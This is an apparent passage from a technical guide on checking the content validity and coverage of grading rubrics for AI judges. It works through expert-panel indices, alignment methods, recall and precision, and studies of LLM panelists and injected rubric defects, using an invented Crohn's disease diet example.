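Here $M$ is the number of items. Suppose the ten panelists rate the Crohn's criteria for relevance, and 10, 10, 10, 8 and 4 of them give A to E a 3 or a 4. The average is 0.84, but universal agreement is only 0.60. In *Development and validation of the Individual Potentials Questionnaire*, six experts' ratings of one part of the questionnaire gave 0.98 by averaging and 0.88 by universal agreement. One expert rejecting one item out of eight would produce both figures. Universal agreement is also harder to reach with a larger panel. If each expert approves a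 sound item 95% of the time, five will all approve it 77% of the time and ten only 60%. Lawshe used "content validity index" for a different quantity, the mean of the CVRs, and some researchers still do.

Panelists may agree by luck on relevance too, so some researchers apply a modified kappa:

$$k = \frac{\text{I-CVI} - P_c}{1 - P_c}, \qquad P_c = \binom{N}{A}\frac{1}{2^N}$$

$A$ is the number of panelists who rated the item relevant, and $P_c$ is the probability of getting exactly that number if each panelist decided by coin toss. In *Development of an extended full-time equivalent framework*, a study of Indian workers who roll cigarettes by hand, several items each got relevant ratings from three of four experts. For these items, $P_c$ is 0.25, and correcting for it lowers the index from 0.75 to 0.67. When eight of ten panelists rate an item relevant, the correction only lowers the index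 from 0.80 to 0.79.

The correction has no effect on an item that every expert approves, because when $A = N$ the I-CVI and the modified kappa $k$ are both 1, whatever the panel size. Two experts who decided by coin toss would both approve an item a quarter of the time, and its modified kappa would then be 1. A team that had only two experts for an Arabic translation of the International Olympic Committee's injury and illness form rightly warned that a panel that small tends to inflate agreement. They suggested larger panels and the modified kappa as remedies, but only a larger panel would help with unanimous items.

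The I-CVI also treats a 3 and a 4 as the same. Aiken's V, named after the psychologist Lewis Aiken, keeps the difference by placing the mean rating $\bar{x}$ on a scale from 0 to 1. For ratings from 1 to $c$,

$$V = \frac{\bar{x} - 1}{c - 1}$$

In *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric validation of the Spanish version of the Orthorexia Nervosa Inventory*, sixteen experts gave one item fourteen 4s, one 3 and one 2, and another item three 4s, twelve 3s and one 2. Both items have an I-CVI of 0.94, but V is 0.94 for the first and 0.71 for the second. In *Design and content validation of the Transcend instrument for family caregivers*, all 30 items had a perfect I-CVI, but V went as low as 0.66, roughly its value when every judge picks the second-highest rating. A high I-CVI with a much lower V is a useful sign that the panel found a rubric criterion acceptable without thinking it important.

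More elaborate models can get more information out of the ratings. Kreitchmann and colleagues (2024) analyzed experts' ratings with item response theory, a family of statistical models for test data. The resulting scores predicted how strongly each item was tied to its factor better than simpler indices did, explaining 11% more of the variance than Aiken's V and 17% more than the I-CVI. A developer with five criteria and ten panelists hardly needs such a model and will learn more from reading the panelists' comments.

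### Matching criteria to parts of the domain

The measures so far take the construct as a whole. In the 1970s Richard Rovinelli and Ronald Hambleton proposed item-objective congruence, which checks whether each item belongs to the particular objective its author had in mind. Panelists rate every item against every objective, with +1 if it clearly measures the objective, 0 if they are unsure and −1 if it clearly does not. The index for an item reduces to half the difference between two averages:

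$$I = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{intended}} - \bar{r}_{\text{others}}}{2}$$

For the Crohn's rubric, the objectives could be the three content areas in the table of specifications. Suppose the panel's ratings of criterion A average +1.0 on foods that worsen symptoms, −0.7 on undernourishment, and −0.9 on medication and complications. Its index is (1.0 − (−0.8))/2 = 0.9. Ratings of criterion B, which the developer meant for medication and complications, average +0.8 there, +0.6 on undernourishment, and +0.2 on foods, so its index is (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.2.

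B can be relevant despite its low score. Advice to see a clinician helps with all three areas, and the original index penalizes that because it assumes each item serves one objective. Later researchers adapted the index for items that serve several objectives. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies such a version to rubrics, with five language-model personas as the panel. B's ratings are still useful because the panel gave it only qualified support on undernourishment, so the developer can't count its 5 points as covering that area.

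Panelists can also rate how well each criterion fits similar constructs. In *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026), panelists rated every item of a workplace questionnaire against its intended definition and against the definitions of two to five similar, established concepts. A rubric developer could likewise ask panelists to rate each criterion against definitions of "safety", "helpfulness" and "readability". Panelists who like the sample menu might call it relevant to safety when they see only that definition, but decide that it fits helpfulness better when they see both. This would catch irrelevant criteria that are easy to approve because good answers often meet them.

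### What the votes depend on

Panelists can vote only on criteria that somebody has written. If the developer deletes D and E after the "essential" vote, the mean CVR rises from 0.44 to 0.87. The deletion is worth making because answers no longer earn points for headings, but the rubric covers no more of the domain than before. An answer that meets the remaining criteria, A, B and C, earns all 12 points and scores 1.0 even if it never mentions undernourishment. A panelist may point out this omission in the comment box, but none of the formulas above include comments.

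The result depends on who is on the panel as well as how many vote for a criterion. Suppose dietitians consider a sample day's meals (criterion D) essential and gastroenterologists do not. D fails with six votes from a panel of six dietitians and four gastroenterologists, but passes with nine if the panel has nine dietitians and one gastroenterologist. With only two dietitians, it scores as low as the headings. The binomial test does not help here, because it tests whether ten undecided people could have produced the result by chance, and the developer did not pick the ten at random. Adding patients could change the result again, since they may care about things that neither profession considers essential.

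A credential does not always show that a panelist knows the subject. The panelists for *Measuring AI Leadership* came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They needed a doctorate, professional or industry experience, and English as a first language, but the doctorate could be in any field. These requirements may be adequate for deciding whether a sentence matches a definition printed beside it, but not for deciding whether a drug interaction belongs in the Crohn's rubric, which takes medical knowledge.

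The wording of the question can reverse the decision. In the invented ratings, six of ten panelists called the sample menu essential, so it failed Lawshe's test, but eight called it relevant, so it passed the 0.78 threshold. Its modified kappa was 0.79, above the 0.74 that the microplastics team and others call excellent. The panelists' answers are consistent, because a menu can be relevant to eating safely without being essential to it. Researchers can avoid some confusion by asking separate questions. For FALCON-AI (2026), a faculty AI literacy scale, four experts rated clarity, relevance and necessity separately.

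Asking whether a criterion is "essential" also works poorly for some rubric items. A penalty for telling the woman to stop her medication describes something the answer must not do, so the panel should vote on whether the rubric needs the penalty. Some criteria in a shared rubric apply only to certain tasks, and panelists need to know which tasks to imagine. The votes also don't determine how many points a criterion should carry. The panel gave C nine votes and D six, but the developer gave C only 2 points and D 4, so the panel should answer a separate question about weights.

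Cost is a further obstacle for a benchmark with a new rubric for every question. Ten physicians rating each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would have to make 485,620 judgments, which would take about 4,000 hours at 30 seconds each. A panel is much more practical for a shared rubric, such as the 29-criterion one in *Health-SCORE*. Developers of larger collections have reason to want a cheaper panel.

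### Language models as panelists

A few studies have compared language models with human panels on psychological and medical questionnaires. In *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025) had ten graduate psychology students rate items from two personality questionnaires using Lawshe's three options. They assigned each item to whichever of five personality traits got the most support, and counted the assignment as correct if it matched the trait in the published questionnaire.

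The models in this study were embedding models, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They did not answer questions or vote. The software assigned each item to the trait whose other items it most resembled. On a questionnaire that describes behavior, the students matched 82% of the items (84% in the paper's table, which disagrees with its text), and the five models matched 64% to 80%. On a questionnaire of short descriptions such as "talkative", the students matched 72% and the models 75% to 97.5%.

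The method has a built-in advantage because it uses the questionnaire's own grouping of all the other items. It cannot find a gap that those items share. If every extraversion item omitted the same part of the trait, the items would still resemble one another and the software would group them correctly. The study is good evidence that embeddings can sort items into known categories, but it has little bearing on whether a rubric has the right categories.

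*Are LLMs better expert judges?*, a preprint, comes closer to an ordinary panel. Its researchers had eleven language models repeatedly rate the relevance of a set of items, including some planted ones that did not belong. They treated each model as a panel and compared it with panels of psychology students and academic experts. Several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were almost perfectly consistent across their repeated ratings and identified the planted items more accurately than the human panels did. But the planted items were conceptually distant from the construct, which made them easy to spot. In a rubric for dietary safety, a criterion about headings would be similarly easy to judge, while one about including a sample menu would be harder.

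In *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*, Boone, Loban and colleagues (2026) tested simulated experts on two new questionnaires about trust between physicians and the families of child patients. They told Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 to play roles such as a pediatric surgeon or a parent in the emergency department. People and models rated each item's relevance from 1 to 9. An item counted as relevant for a panel if at least two-thirds of its members rated it 7 or higher.

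In the first round, three people and the simulated panels judged whether each item fitted its assigned dimension of trust. They agreed on 90.9% of the family items and 88.9% of the physician items. In the second round, the panels judged whether the items suited brief pediatric visits. Boone and colleagues used only Claude in this round, because it had differed least from the people in the first. Claude agreed with a panel of seven people on 90.9% of the family items and with a panel of five on 100% of the physician items. The first round took the people two weeks and the models two hours.

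These percentages were easy to reach because there were few bad items to find. In the second round, every persona rated all 18 physician items relevant and the human panel approved them all, so software that approved every item without reading it would also have reached 100% agreement. The two panels disagreed on 2 of the 22 family items. The personas' average ratings imply that they rejected at most one item, so the people must have rejected at least one that the model approved. The models' mean ratings were higher than the people's in six of eight comparisons, although only one of the differences was statistically significant.

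One of the study's corrections shows that relevance ratings, even when people give them, can miss overlap between items that are each relevant on their own. An item about whether the doctor was honest scored 0.97 and 0.94 on the content validity index in the two rounds, but four of the seven people in the second round wanted to remove it because another item already covered whether the doctor was transparent.

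Lawshe's pass mark also assumes that panelists form their opinions independently, which a simulated panel doesn't do. Ten "essential" votes from ten runs of one model give a CVR of 1.0, and in the table the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 1,000. But if the model hasn't learned the link between Crohn's disease and undernourishment, all ten runs will probably miss it. Asking one run to act as a dietitian and another as a surgeon changes the instructions, but the knowledge still comes from the same model. Boone and colleagues suggest that a shared underlying model may explain why their personas agreed with one another more than the people did.

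*Mini-review* (Stanton, 2026), a survey of AI in developing psychological scales, adds that a new model release can make earlier results hard to reproduce. It also cites a study in which language models had difficulty generating the responses of minority groups. This weakens the case for simulating patients in particular, because developers recruit patients to learn what other people would not think of. Human panelists may also ask a chatbot for help, so recruiting people does not guarantee human opinions. The FALCON-AI researchers showed their experts the items only during live video interviews, partly to discourage this.

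This evidence suggests that a model can reasonably be used first to screen out criteria with no connection to the construct, before people spend time on them. Its approval of a criterion is much weaker evidence that the criterion belongs. A developer who wants to rely on the model further can test it by mixing plausible but wrong criteria, such as "recommends a high-fiber diet" for a patient whose bowel has narrowed, with the real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones it rejects.

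## Finding the criteria that are missing

A panel that rates criteria one at a time can approve every criterion in a rubric that leaves out half of the construct it is meant to measure. When Aich and colleagues deleted half the criteria from 60 expert-written rubrics, the average content validity ratio (CVR) from their simulated panel stayed about the same. To find missing criteria, someone has to start from the domain and check whether the rubric covers each part of it.

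### Asking what is absent

The easiest way to find missing criteria is to ask the panel directly, "What could make an answer to this woman unsafe that none of these criteria would catch?" A panel reviewed the draft of WebMedQual, a scale for judging health websites. According to an abstract reprinted in *Sample records for developing assessment items*, the draft had 104 items, cut from 384 collected from 26 sources. Four of the six reviewers replied, and the review led to nine items being removed, ten revised and three added. The review may have added so few because the 26 sources had left little out, or because the reviewers were too tired after rating 104 items to think of more.

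Panelists who read criteria A to E first will probably think along the same lines as the developer. It is better to give them only the definition of safe dietary advice and have them write their own requirements before they see the rubric. Showing them sample answers also helps, but they may not think of undernourishment if none of the answers mentions it. For *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on writing software documentation, project maintainers built rubrics from their comments on candidate documents. The paper cautions that such reviewers can miss a gap that no candidate addresses.

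### Mapping the rubric onto the plan

The panel can check the rubric against the table of specifications. In the matching task that Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe, panelists decide which content area and which kind of performance each test item measures. One common rule accepts an item's place in the table if at least seven of ten panelists agree with it. Once the panelists have placed every rubric criterion in the same way, the developer can see which cells of the table are empty.

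An index from Andrew Porter, an education researcher, also takes the weights into account. It is essentially the overlap between two tables:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_c \min(p_c, r_c)$$

Here $p_c$ is the share that the plan gives to cell $c$, and $r_c$ is the rubric's share. In the Crohn's rubric, criterion A puts 25% of the points in a cell that the plan gives 20%, so it contributes 0.20 to the overlap. C contributes 0.10. B contributes 0.10 if panelists count it only toward medication and complications, or 0.25 if they spread it over all three content areas as the plan does. The total is therefore 0.40 or 0.55, depending on how they read B. Porter set no pass mark. Aich and colleagues compute a related representativeness score for rubrics, using objectives supplied by simulated experts.

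Language models can also do the mapping. In *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, a model receives a list of requirements extracted from the task prompt and marks each one as covered, partial or uncovered. It has to cite the criterion that covers the requirement, and a general criterion such as "the response is well-organized" doesn't count. The check is strict, but it only tests coverage of the requirements in the prompt. A list drawn only from the woman's question about what she should eat might contain nothing about undernourishment, and a rubric that omitted it could still get full marks for coverage. A developer can avoid this by taking the requirements from the domain definition instead.

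### Webb's alignment criteria

American states have to show that their school tests match their curriculum standards, so they commission alignment studies. WestEd (2021), a research organization that conducts these studies, describes how reviewers match each test item to the standards, then check the whole pool for gaps. One of the most popular methods, according to NCME's *Content Alignment in Standards based Educational Assessment Overview* (2025), comes from Norman Webb of the University of Wisconsin. Each broad standard contains several specific objectives, and *Webb Alignment Criteria* sets four main tests of alignment.

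| Criterion | What reviewers check | Acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | Whether the test has items on each standard | At least 6 items per standard |
| Depth of knowledge | Whether items demand thinking as complex as their objectives do | At least 50% of items |
| Range of knowledge | How many of a standard's objectives have an item | At least 50% of objectives |
| Balance of representation | How evenly the items are spread over those objectives | Index of at least 0.7 |

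The balance index is

$$\text{balance} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{O}\left|\frac{1}{O} - \frac{h_k}{H}\right|$$

where $O$ is the number of objectives with at least one item, $h_k$ is the number of items on objective $k$, and $H$ is the total number of matches.

A rubric can meet these pass marks despite a serious omission. Suppose the developer treats safe dietary advice as one standard and its three content areas as objectives. Criterion A matches foods, criteria B and C both match medication and complications, and no criterion matches undernourishment. The rubric passes on range because two of the three objectives have a criterion. It also passes on balance, with an index of 0.83, because the formula skips objectives that have no items. If the developer instead treats each content area as a standard, undernourishment fails on categorical concurrence, but so do the other two areas, because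 each has fewer than six criteria.

Webb chose the cutoffs for student tests. On Webb's assumptions about reliability, six items would classify about 63% of students the same way on two equivalent tests. A rubric doesn't need six criteria per risk for this purpose, and covering half of the risks would not be enough. A developer who borrows the method should mark the objectives that must have a criterion regardless of the percentage covered. The abstract of Webb's *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments* (2007) describes the cutoffs as pragmatic decisions and leaves unresolved how much alignment is good enough.

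The depth criterion transfers better, because a rubric can mention a subject without requiring much about it. B, for example, accepts any referral to a clinician. The method also produces specific repairs. In *Alignment Analysis of Reading Standards and Assessments*, Webb recommended replacing eight items on Wisconsin's third-grade reading test and ten on the fourth-grade test with harder ones on analyzing text, and adding or substituting two or three on evaluating and extending it.

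All this depends on reviewers agreeing about which items match which objectives. Webb, Herman and Webb (2006), in *Alignment of Mathematics State-level Standards and Assessments*, found substantial disagreement, and alignment looked weaker once they accounted for it. Webb's method averages the reviewers' counts, which can hide disagreement because two reviewers may each find six items for a standard without choosing the same six. The Achieve method instead requires reviewers to reach consensus.

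### Similarity ratings

Panelists who know the plan may be generous in finding that the items fit it. To avoid this, Stephen Sireci and Kurt Geisinger had experts rate how similar the items were to one another, without telling them the intended categories. Multidimensional scaling then turns the ratings into a map. In a simple version, software looks for positions that minimize

$$\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij} - \delta_{ij})^2$$

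where $\delta_{ij}$ is how different the experts consider items $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them on the map. If the plan describes the test well, items from the same content area should form a cluster. Sireci and Geisinger (1995), in *Using Subject-Matter Experts to Assess Content Representation*, evaluated an expanded version on a national licensing examination and a standardized test.

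For the Crohn's rubric, experts might place A near D because both concern food, B near C because both concern medical care, and E far from the others. The developer expected clusters for foods, undernourishment and medication, so they would notice that the undernourishment cluster is missing, but only because the plan mentions it. A developer could find gaps more easily by mixing the plan's requirements in with the criteria and looking for requirements with no criterion nearby.

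The number of ratings grows quickly, since $n$ items make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Five criteria need 10 ratings from each expert, while the 29 in *Health-SCORE* would need 406. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond mention that sorting items into groups or rating only a sample of them can reduce the burden.

### Recall and precision

If another rubric exists for the same task, the developer can compare the two. Suppose a gastroenterologist and a dietitian, who haven't seen A to E, write eight requirements for an answer to the woman's question. Their list becomes the reference rubric.

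| Reference requirement | Matching criterion |
|---|---|
| Names foods likely to worsen her symptoms | A |
| Tells her to discuss changes in diet with a clinician | B |
| Asks about her symptoms and medication | C |
| Suggests meals she could eat | D |
| Warns against cutting out so many foods that she loses weight | None |
| Explains which symptoms need urgent care | None |
| Tells her to keep taking her medication | None |
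| Asks whether her bowel has narrowed | None |

Recall is the share of reference requirements that the rubric matches, here 4/8 = 0.50. Precision is the share of the rubric's own criteria that match something in the reference, here 4/5 = 0.80, because E matches nothing. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.50}{0.80 + 0.50} = 0.62$$

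A rubric with recall of 0.80 and precision of 0.50 would have the same F1. It might well be better for safety, since it would miss fewer of the clinicians' requirements. The ordinary formulas also weight every requirement equally.

All three figures depend on what counts as a match, so they mean little without the matching rule. C requires an answer to ask about symptoms and medication, and one of the unmatched requirements is to ask about a narrowed bowel. A lenient matcher might pair them because both involve asking about the woman's condition, but an answer could meet either without meeting the other. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated rubrics with expert ones for 105 HealthBench questions. F1 was around 0.5 when a model graded the similarity of criteria, and as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion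 to logically entail the other.

Skalnes and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no matching. A model edits an answer as lightly as possible so that it meets every criterion in one rubric, and a judge then counts how many criteria in the other rubric the answer failed before and now meets. Answers edited to satisfy rubrics generated by Claude Opus 5 met a net 11% of the expert criteria they had failed. For the two other generators, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Editing answers to violate the generated rubrics made them fail 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met.

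An answer rewritten to break a whole rubric is probably bad in many ways, which makes the large figure less impressive. The small figure is more worrying because it suggests that the expert criteria included in the generated rubrics were mostly ones the answers already met. The generated rubrics missed the expert criteria where the answers fell short, which are the ones a developer most needs to improve a model.

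### Criteria that were generated but not chosen

A generated rubric can miss a requirement because the model never produced it or because a later step discarded it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, separated these failures in legal due diligence, the checks that lawyers and analysts make before a deal. They took 20 tasks from Harvey LAB, an open benchmark of legal work with source documents and handwritten rubrics. They developed their method on 16 and tested it on the other four, which had 5 to 17 documents and 58 to 73 reference criteria each. One criterion requires the executive summary to include a total contract value of $43.2 million.

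Five processes, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, generated the candidate criteria. One proposed them freely from the task and documents. Three others searched systematically, one through the provisions of each contract, one through mentions of the same entity in different documents, and one through stated facts that the finished analysis should reflect. The fifth revised existing candidates to restore missing figures, dates and references. Removing duplicates left 336 to 478 candidates per task. The same model then decided which reference criteria had an equivalent among the candidates. Average recall, the share of reference criteria with an equivalent, was 0.876.

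Few reviewers would want a rubric with 400 criteria, so the method ranks the candidates without using the reference. It scores each one by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbors in the pool, assuming that a requirement that recurs often is likely to matter. The top 60 candidates reached a recall of only 0.349.

To find out how much of this loss was due to ranking, Karkehabadi and colleagues selected candidates from the same pool by comparing them with the expert reference rubric. Their greedy procedure picks the candidate that matches the most reference criteria, then the one that matches the most of those still unmatched, and so on. Because it needs the expert rubric as an input, the procedure works only as a diagnostic and can't be used to build a new rubric.

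| Criteria kept | Recall, ranked without the reference | Recall, greedy selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 | 0.368 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 0.573 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 | 0.527 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 | 0.345 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 | 0.154 |

At 60 criteria, the ranked rubric misses 65.1% of the reference. The pool has no match for 12.4% of the reference, so those criteria were never generated. The other 52.7% of the reference had matches in the pool, but they were ranked too low. Greedy selection does not always find the best subset, but at 60 criteria it covers every part of the reference that the pool can match, so no other subset could cover more.

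The ranking fails because it gives repeated criteria higher scores. If a model wrote "see a doctor" in thirty slightly different ways and warned about undernourishment once, the thirty versions would raise one another's scores and the warning would fall in the ranking. Two methods that used a language model to prune the pool did even worse. Each lowered F1 by 0.098, while filtering by recurrence raised it by 0.066.

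The problem was large on all four tasks, with recall for the top 60 ranging from 0.315 to 0.373, against 0.863 to 0.897 for greedy selection. These results don't establish that selection is usually the bottleneck, because two of the tasks belong to the same family, all four come from one field, and the gap measures the weakness of one simple ranking method. The published margins of 0.02 to 0.04 reflect variation between criteria within a task, not variation between tasks.

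The matches should also be treated with caution, because no human checked them and the same model wrote the candidates and judged the matches. On one industry task, 30 candidates matched 48 of the 58 reference criteria, so some candidates must have matched more than one. Those candidates may have been usefully broad, or the judge may have been lenient. With a stricter judge on one development task, recall was 0.763. If many of the matches are too generous, more of the missing criteria were never generated, and ranking accounts for a smaller share of them.

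### When the reference is incomplete

Recall and precision are both calculated as if the reference rubric were complete, but the clinicians who wrote it can overlook things too. Suppose the developer adds a sensible criterion that the two clinicians did not think of, F, which requires an answer to ask about past eating disorders before recommending a restrictive diet. Recall stays at 0.50, but precision falls from 0.80 to 0.67 and F1 from 0.62 to 0.57, even though the rubric has improved. A requirement that is missing from both rubrics affects neither recall nor precision, so these scores cannot reveal the omission. D counts as a match because it corresponds to the clinicians' request for meals, although the developer's definition of safety does not call for them.

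The usual vocabulary makes this worse. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) and *RubricBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both label generated criteria "hallucinations" when they have no sufficiently close match in the reference. The scoring prompt in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which derives rubrics from experts' inline comments, instructs the judge to lower precision when a rubric adds concerns that the original did not raise. A criterion that is new to the experts may be invented, trivial or important, and these measures do not distinguish between the three.

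*DoGBench* compared generated rubrics with maintainers' rubrics on 23 documentation tasks. The generated rubrics covered 220 of the maintainers' 242 criteria (90.9% recall), but only 216 of the 361 generated criteria had a match (59.8% precision). Of the rest, 8 partly conflicted with the maintainers' rubrics and 137 had no counterpart in them. *DoGBench* classified 76 of those 137 as routine or defensive checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as a safeguard against fabricated content. Accepting all 76 as valid would raise precision to 80.9%.

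Experts who later read the generated rubrics often agreed with criteria they had not thought of themselves. This follow-up was small and informal, and agreeing with a plausible criterion is easier than explaining why it should be removed. The researchers also acknowledge that maintainers may consider many of the extra criteria less important. The unmatched criteria are clearly not all errors, but the study does not show how many deserve points.

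One reply is to have people adjudicate the unmatched criteria. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, recommends treating the expert's marking sheet as a reference, not as the only right answer, and classifying deviations before counting any as errors. If the clinicians accepted F, they would add it to their list. Five of the developer's six criteria would then match five of the clinicians' nine requirements, raising the rubric's F1 to 0.67. Adjudicators should not know who wrote each criterion. They should also see some of the matched criteria, because otherwise they will learn to assume that every criterion they see is an addition.

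Often the harder question is how much a valid criterion matters. How often answers mention a detail is poor evidence of whether they need to. Two AI agents generating one *DoGBench* rubric disagreed about the documentation for a feature that let users enter several file paths at once. Both accepted that the software also preserved web addresses. One wanted to require the documentation to mention this, partly because most of the candidate documents did. The other replied that the original request and its tests concerned only local files, and they agreed to treat mentioning it as a bonus.

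Pooling criteria from several authors reduces the chance that one person's oversight becomes the standard. Pooling also helps when the authors are models. On the two tasks where Karkehabadi and colleagues could combine their pool with a rubric from a single request to the same model, recall reached 0.934, compared with 0.895 and 0.829 separately. But authors can differ in what they consider good as well as in what they remember. One *DoGBench* maintainer wanted each page to be self-contained, while another preferred to reveal detail gradually. A pooled rubric that contained both demands would penalize every document on at least one of them. *SoK* also suggests including a second expert's independent marking sheet as a baseline. If another gastroenterologist recovers only 60% of the reference, a model that recovers 60% has matched a human expert.

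Developers can keep adding authors until new ones contribute nothing more, a point that qualitative researchers call saturation. When they reach it depends on who the new authors are. Karkehabadi and colleagues gained at most 0.015 in recall by generating more criteria along the same lines, but between 0.06 and 0.10 from each new way of searching the documents. A developer who had only repeated the original search would have seen recall level off and stopped too early. Similarly, a dietitian might add several requirements even after ten more gastroenterologists had added almost none.

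The overlap between two people's lists of requirements can be used to estimate how many requirements both people missed, just as ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Suppose a dietitian lists eight requirements and a nurse lists six, four of which are also on the dietitian's list. The nurse found half of the dietitian's requirements. If the nurse also found half of all the requirements, the total is 12. The two lists contain 10 between them, so about two are missing. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent and that every requirement is equally easy to think of. In practice both people will remember the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of what is missing too low.

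## Testing the measures on rubrics with known defects

Lawshe's ratio, relevance ratings and alignment indices come from work on tests for people. A researcher can check whether they also detect faults in a judge's rubric by damaging a sound rubric in a known way and seeing which measures change. Researchers at Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for training and evaluating models, ran this experiment on rubrics for professional and programming tasks.

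Before testing the measures, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) needed a list of faults. In the first version of their study, *RIFT*, three experts criticized 85 rubrics over four rounds. GPT-5.2 proposed categories from their critiques, and the experts revised the categories until they found no new kinds of failure. The final list had eight failure modes. When the experts used it to label rubrics, their average kappa was 0.64, a respectable level of agreement, though they still disagreed on some labels.

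The current version, by Aich and colleagues, has nine modes and tests them on different rubrics. It separates criteria that grade the wrong thing from criteria that are merely too strict. The first version combined these into one category, which had the lowest agreement among its annotators. The current version also drops a category for rubrics that barely distinguish good answers from bad ones, and adds one for badly set weights. The Crohn's rubric examples below are invented.

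| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The wording leaves the verdict to taste | "Gives appropriate advice about food" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check facts but has nothing to check them against | "Everything it says about food is correct" |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | "Names harmful foods and advises seeing a clinician" |
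| Missing criteria | No criterion covers a requirement | Nothing on undernourishment |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the task | "Lists exactly seven foods, in a table" |
| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Advises seeing a clinician" and "recommends consulting a doctor" |
| Hackable | An answer can pass on a superficial feature | "Mentions at least ten foods" |
| Misaligned | The criterion grades the wrong objective | "Helps her lose weight" |
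| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor criteria can make up for failing an essential one | Headings earn 4 points, asking about medication 2 |

Aich and colleagues count the first three as failures of reliability and the other six as failures of content validity.

### What the signals picked up

The experiment began with 60 human-written rubrics from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from professional occupations, and Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line work. In one GDPval task, a paramedic reviews a county's heart attack cases for a quality report. For each failure mode except weighting, the researchers damaged about half of the criteria in every rubric. For 15 tasks, they also made versions with about a quarter and about three quarters of the criteria damaged. This produced 720 damaged rubrics, 90 for each of eight modes. One mode only required deleting criteria, while for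 the other seven a language model rewrote, merged or duplicated them.

The researchers then computed 17 signals for each rubric. One is the mean CVR from a simulated panel. Others measure how relevant the criteria are, how many concern the core of the task, how well they together represent the task, and how much they repeat one another. Several are counts, including the total number of criteria. The table gives the changes in three signals as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the spread of the changes.

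| Failure mode | Mean CVR | Weighted relevance | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable | −2.83 | −2.07 | no change |
| Rigid | −2.04 | −0.55 | no change |
| Misaligned | −1.85 | −0.73 | no change |
| Redundant | no clear change | +0.31 | +2.30 |
| Non-atomic | no clear change | +1.50 | −2.47 |
| Missing criteria | no clear change | no clear change | −2.30 |
| Subjective language | no clear change | slight fall | no change |
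| Ungrounded verification | no clear change | slight fall | no change |

CVR worked well on criteria that require the wrong thing. It can usually distinguish a hackable rubric from a clean one even without a clean version of the same rubric, which a developer would rarely have. A randomly chosen hackable rubric has a higher mean CVR than a randomly chosen clean one only 13% of the time. CVR also fell further as the damage spread, so it gives some idea of severity. The result does not seem specific to GPT-5.5, which did the original ratings. When two Claude models and a Gemini model rated the rubrics for these three modes, the effects were about as large, from −1.89 to −2.51.

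The drop was bigger for GDPval than for Terminal-Bench. Making criteria too rigid lowered the mean CVR by 0.87 in GDPval's rubrics and by 0.42 in Terminal-Bench's. Aich and colleagues suggest that criteria written in ordinary prose can be damaged more in this way. A cutoff that works for reports might therefore miss bad criteria in a technical checklist.

Deleting criteria changed five signals, but four of them were counts, which fall after any deletion. A developer cannot tell from a count of seven criteria whether the rubric is complete or has lost seven more. The fifth signal, representativeness, fell by a modest 0.38, and it fell by the same amount for hackable and rigid rubrics. So developers can learn little from the signals about missing criteria, the fault that matters most for coverage, unless they already know what the complete rubric looked like.

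A simple linear classifier given all 17 signals identified the injected defect with 75.0% accuracy on tasks that were not in its training data, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A strong language model asked to name the defect directly was correct 56.7% of the time, so the signals carry information that the model did not pick up on its own. For example, the ungrounded verification defect did not change any signal much, but the classifier still caught 78% of cases from a slight fall in relevance without a fall in CVR.

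Still, 75% is probably optimistic for ordinary use. Three of the eight defects change the number of criteria, which makes them easier to tell apart when every rubric gets the same dose. Each damaged rubric also had only one kind of defect, usually in half its criteria. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that real faults are subtler and overlap. The Crohn's rubric, for example, has at least three faults at once, and its worst omission is a single criterion.

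### Why merging criteria raises the relevance score

Merging two criteria makes a rubric worse because an answer can no longer get credit for meeting only one of them. Yet weighted relevance rose sharply when the researchers merged criteria, and rose further as they merged more. Raters find a merged criterion more relevant because it covers more of the task than either of its parts.

Suppose panelists rate the relevance of criteria A to E from 1 to 4, and the average ratings are 3.6, 3.0, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.0, for a mean of 2.88. The developer then merges B and C into "advises seeing a clinician and asks about current symptoms and medication". The panel gives the merged criterion 3.8 because it covers two important things, and the mean for the four criteria rises to 3.05.

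The scores get worse, though, because the merged criterion awards either all 7 of its points or none. The tidy answer sends the woman to a clinician but asks her nothing, so its score falls from 18 points to 13. An otherwise identical answer that didn't send her to a clinician either would also get 13.

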